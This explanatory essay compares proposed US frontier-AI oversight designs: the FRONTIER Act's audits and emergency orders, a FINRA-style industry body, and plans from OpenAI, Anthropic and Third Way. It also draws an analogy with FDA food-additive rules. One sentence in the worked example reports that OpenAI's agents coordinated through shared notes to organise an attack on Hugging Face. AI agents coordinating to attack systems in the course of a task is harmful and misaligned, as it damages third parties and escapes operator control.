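Most AI proposals before Congress avoid a veto over each release. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its main sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, drew it from their broader Great American AI Act.

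The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning by the same developer. The duties increase with the developer's size.

1. Every developer of such a model publishes a report on it before or at the moment of deployment, including the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. It also reports serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
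2. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also publishes a safety framework, registers with the department and pays for a yearly audit.
3. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, the developer must also retain a licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organization. The auditor reports at least every six months and covers models that the company uses only internally.

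The second tier covers companies that earn fairly little but spend a lot, which California's $500 million revenue threshold misses. But the bill lets officials only raise the computing threshold, so Congress would have to pass another law to lower it as training methods improve.

The auditors apply a standard very close to the one used to approve products. They judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A model that fails the audit can still be released and stay on the market. Only the Commerce Secretary can block it, by finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

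*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, argues that the bill's main gap is that no auditor or official has to decide before launch whether a model should be blocked.

The bill would also limit the government by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would have to give its basis, describe any fix that would be enough and state the criteria for lifting it. Anthropic received no such public account in June. But the limit applies only to actions taken because of such a risk, so a president who restricted a model to keep technology from a foreign army could argue that it did not apply.

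The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Five other designs

Other proposals would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, reports that Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both proposed versions during the summer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop another, which the White House was reviewing in July.

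In Thomas's own design, every developer with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations would have to join. The body's staff would test each model before deployment, including models for internal use, and a levy on computing providers would pay for it. Thomas argues that Congress would never pay civil servants the roughly $1 million a year that good AI engineers earn, but has repeatedly accepted such bodies in finance and energy. Industry could capture the body, so Thomas would give independent members a majority of two or three seats on the board and let a government agency write a rule itself if the industry's version fell short. The president could not remove board members, but could still put pressure on the agency that oversees them.

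OpenAI has proposed compulsory testing without a veto. The government would learn about a dangerous model before its public release, but would need a separate power to block it. According to Thomas, OpenAI's policy paper also treats CAISI as the natural centre of expertise. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates criticised the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws.

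Sexton wants either CAISI or licensed auditors to make a compulsory decision before every frontier release. In the memo, Sexton denies that the aim is a standing government veto, but also argues that a model that fails the review should not reach the public. CAISI would therefore have a veto if it were the one making the decision.

Developer licensing copes best with constant updates, but a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model.

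| Design | Who tests | Who can block a model | On what ground | If nobody decides in time | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, plus licensed auditors for the largest | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Release goes ahead, and existing orders expire | Department hearing, then federal court |
| OpenAI's plan | Government testers | Nobody | None | Release goes ahead | Not needed |
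| FINRA-style body (Thomas) | The body's staff | The body, or the agency above it | Failing the body's safety tests | No deadline proposed, but the model must pass first | Board, agency, then federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Release goes ahead | Through the courts |
| Third Way (Sexton) | CAISI or licensed auditors | CAISI, or the auditors if Congress lets them | The model is not safe to release | No deadline proposed, but the model must pass first | None proposed |
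| Developer licensing | The developer, under inspection | The regulator, by suspending the licence | Unsafe practices | Release goes ahead while the licence is valid | Depends on the law |

Salvador's certification scheme would sit closest to Third Way's, with the regulator involved from before training.

### One release under three designs

Suppose one of the largest developers finishes a hosted model that breaks into 60 percent of the networks in a test, and wants to launch it on 1 March. It also plans a small software update for 15 March that would let the model's agents leave notes for one another. OpenAI's agents used much the same ability to organise the attack on Hugging Face, but the update looks routine and doesn't change the weights.

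Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can publish its risk report and launch the model on the same day. Suppose it does so on 1 March, and the auditor concludes on 6 March that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The auditor has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who serves a provisional order on 11 March, when the model has been public for ten days. The order can last until 25 April. The developer has until 21 March to ask for a hearing, and if it waits until that day, the Secretary has until 20 April to decide. A final order can then last 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer cannot go to court before the final order except on constitutional grounds, so its model could be off the market for more than six weeks without court review.

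If there is no order, the developer first decides whether the update is a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and gives adding a feature as an example. If the update qualifies, the developer publishes another report and can release the update the same day. Otherwise, the developer can release the update without another report. The bill requires officials to write criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days of it becoming law. They would have few cases to draw on, so the first criteria would probably need revising after incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

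Under Thomas's FINRA-style body, the model cannot launch on 1 March unless it has passed the body's tests. Staff might pass a borderline model if the developer agreed to monitor it more strictly. For the update, the body could write a general rule that allows bug fixes but requires a new test whenever agents gain a way to communicate. The rule would apply to every member at once, and industry engineers would probably understand the problem sooner than officials. But several members might be planning the same feature, which would give them a reason to keep the rule weak. The independent majority on the board would have to notice this, and the supervising agency would have to approve the rule before it took effect.

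Under the CAISI version of Third Way's plan, officials would decide before 1 March whether the model was safe to release. Sexton would give defenders of critical infrastructure access first, so hospitals and power companies might get the model in March and the public later. The plan requires evaluation to continue after release but leaves open whether a small update needs a new decision. If an update does need one, two decisions in two weeks would use up a month of CAISI's usual output. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million (ABC News reported $10 million) and wants at least $100 million a year.

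The FRONTIER Act handles the updates most easily, but it applies to the launch only after the model is released. Third Way's plan offers the strongest check on the launch but could stall on the updates. The FINRA-style body could handle both reasonably well if its board resisted pressure from its members.

### Private experts and American food

Several of these designs rely on private experts whom the company pays, as US food law has since 1958. A new food additive needs the FDA's approval, but Congress exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe. A company can decide, with experts it chooses, that its ingredient qualifies and start selling it without telling the FDA.

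Companies can also notify the FDA voluntarily, and the agency then replies either that it has no questions or that the evidence is too weak. Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined 451 of these notices in 2013. In every case, the people who had judged the ingredient safe were the manufacturer's employees, employees of a consultancy it had hired, or a panel that one of the two had picked. The study covered only companies that had chosen to notify the FDA, and nobody has a full list of those that had not.

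The system has let through many harmless ingredients quickly, but it can also let a company sell something that no independent scientist has examined. In 2022 the meal company Daily Harvest sold a lentil dish containing flour made from tara seeds. Almost 400 people reported falling ill, and more than 130 of them went to hospital. Two years later, the FDA concluded that tara flour did not meet the standard for the exemption.

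In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA to explore ending the practice of letting companies decide in private that their ingredients are safe. The government's regulatory agenda that September listed a proposed rule that would make companies notify the FDA. The rule would show officials what companies are adding to food, but the companies would still choose the experts who judge its safety.

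The FRONTIER Act avoids the worst of this. Its auditors must be licensed and independent of the AI industry, and they send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time. Officials can order a second assessment to check the first. Auditors also have good reason to report failures. An auditor loses its licence if the models it verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make.

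But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose there are five auditors, and each would independently fail a dangerous model 80 percent of the time. If the government assigned one at random, the model would pass 20 percent of the time. A developer that knew every auditor's verdict in advance would have a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8^5) of finding at least one that would pass the model. Developers will not know the verdicts in advance, but they will soon learn which auditors are lenient. Assigning auditors would remove most of this advantage, but the bill does not require it.

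The bill also protects licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This protection may be necessary to persuade any firm to take the job, since none could pay for a disaster on that scale. But it makes losing the licence the main penalty for a careless audit, and officials may hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three firms can do the work.

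### Keeping a veto for a few releases

The argument for keeping some case-by-case approval is strongest for open-weight models with a dangerous ability, because emergency powers do not work on them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can publish its risk report at the same time as the weights, so officials might first learn of the danger after thousands of people have copies. A smaller developer would also have no licensed auditor who might have noticed the danger in advance.

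A law could require approval only for publishing the weights of models that score above a public threshold on tests of hacking or biological weapons capability. Hosted models would stay under general rules, with audits and emergency orders. If there were five such releases a year and each review took 30 days, an average of 0.4 reviews would be under way at any time, so one good team could handle them with little queueing. The team could also study each model properly because it wouldn't have to review hundreds of updates.

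Fewer cases could need individual review over time. If reviewers found that a certain method removed knowledge about viruses from a model and that every attempt to restore the knowledge failed, they could publish the method and require only notice for models that used it. Refuelling missions gained class approval this way. The approach depends on officials publishing their reasons, which the bank regulators did not do.

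### The argument against any veto

Opponents can reply that a narrow veto seldom stays narrow. Officials have more to fear from approving a dangerous model than from delaying a useful one, which gives them a reason to lower the threshold and keep asking for more evidence. The FDIC only asked banks for notice, yet some ended up waiting indefinitely. A president who wanted to punish a developer would also need only one delay, and the law would put the burden of proof on the company.

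A veto on American weights would also do little about foreign ones. Thomas accepts that no scheme will stop a determined user from getting a foreign model, and would instead make American companies that deploy one responsible for its safety. That could make a bank more careful, but it wouldn't deter a criminal. A veto might therefore deprive American researchers and small companies of good domestic models while attackers download similar ones from abroad.

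The strongest argument against a veto is that a milder rule could provide most of the protection. The rule could require a developer to give the government its model 30 days before publishing the weights. Officials would test the model while its release could still be stopped, and could issue an emergency order if they found a serious danger. If they found none, the developer could publish without asking permission.

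This rule and a veto differ when the evidence is unclear. Suppose again that a harmless release brings a benefit of 10 and a harmful one does harm of 190, and that reviewers with a veto stop 80 percent of harmful releases and 10 percent of harmless ones. Under the notice rule, officials have to prove the danger, so suppose they stop only half of the harmful releases but none of the harmless ones. If p is the share of releases that are harmful, the average value is 9(1 − p) − 38p with a veto and 10(1 − p) − 95p with notice. The veto is better if p is above about 1.7 percent.

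With these numbers, someone who thinks 1 percent of such releases would be harmful should prefer notice, and someone who thinks 3 percent would be should prefer a veto. At five releases a year, it would take decades to find out which of them was right.
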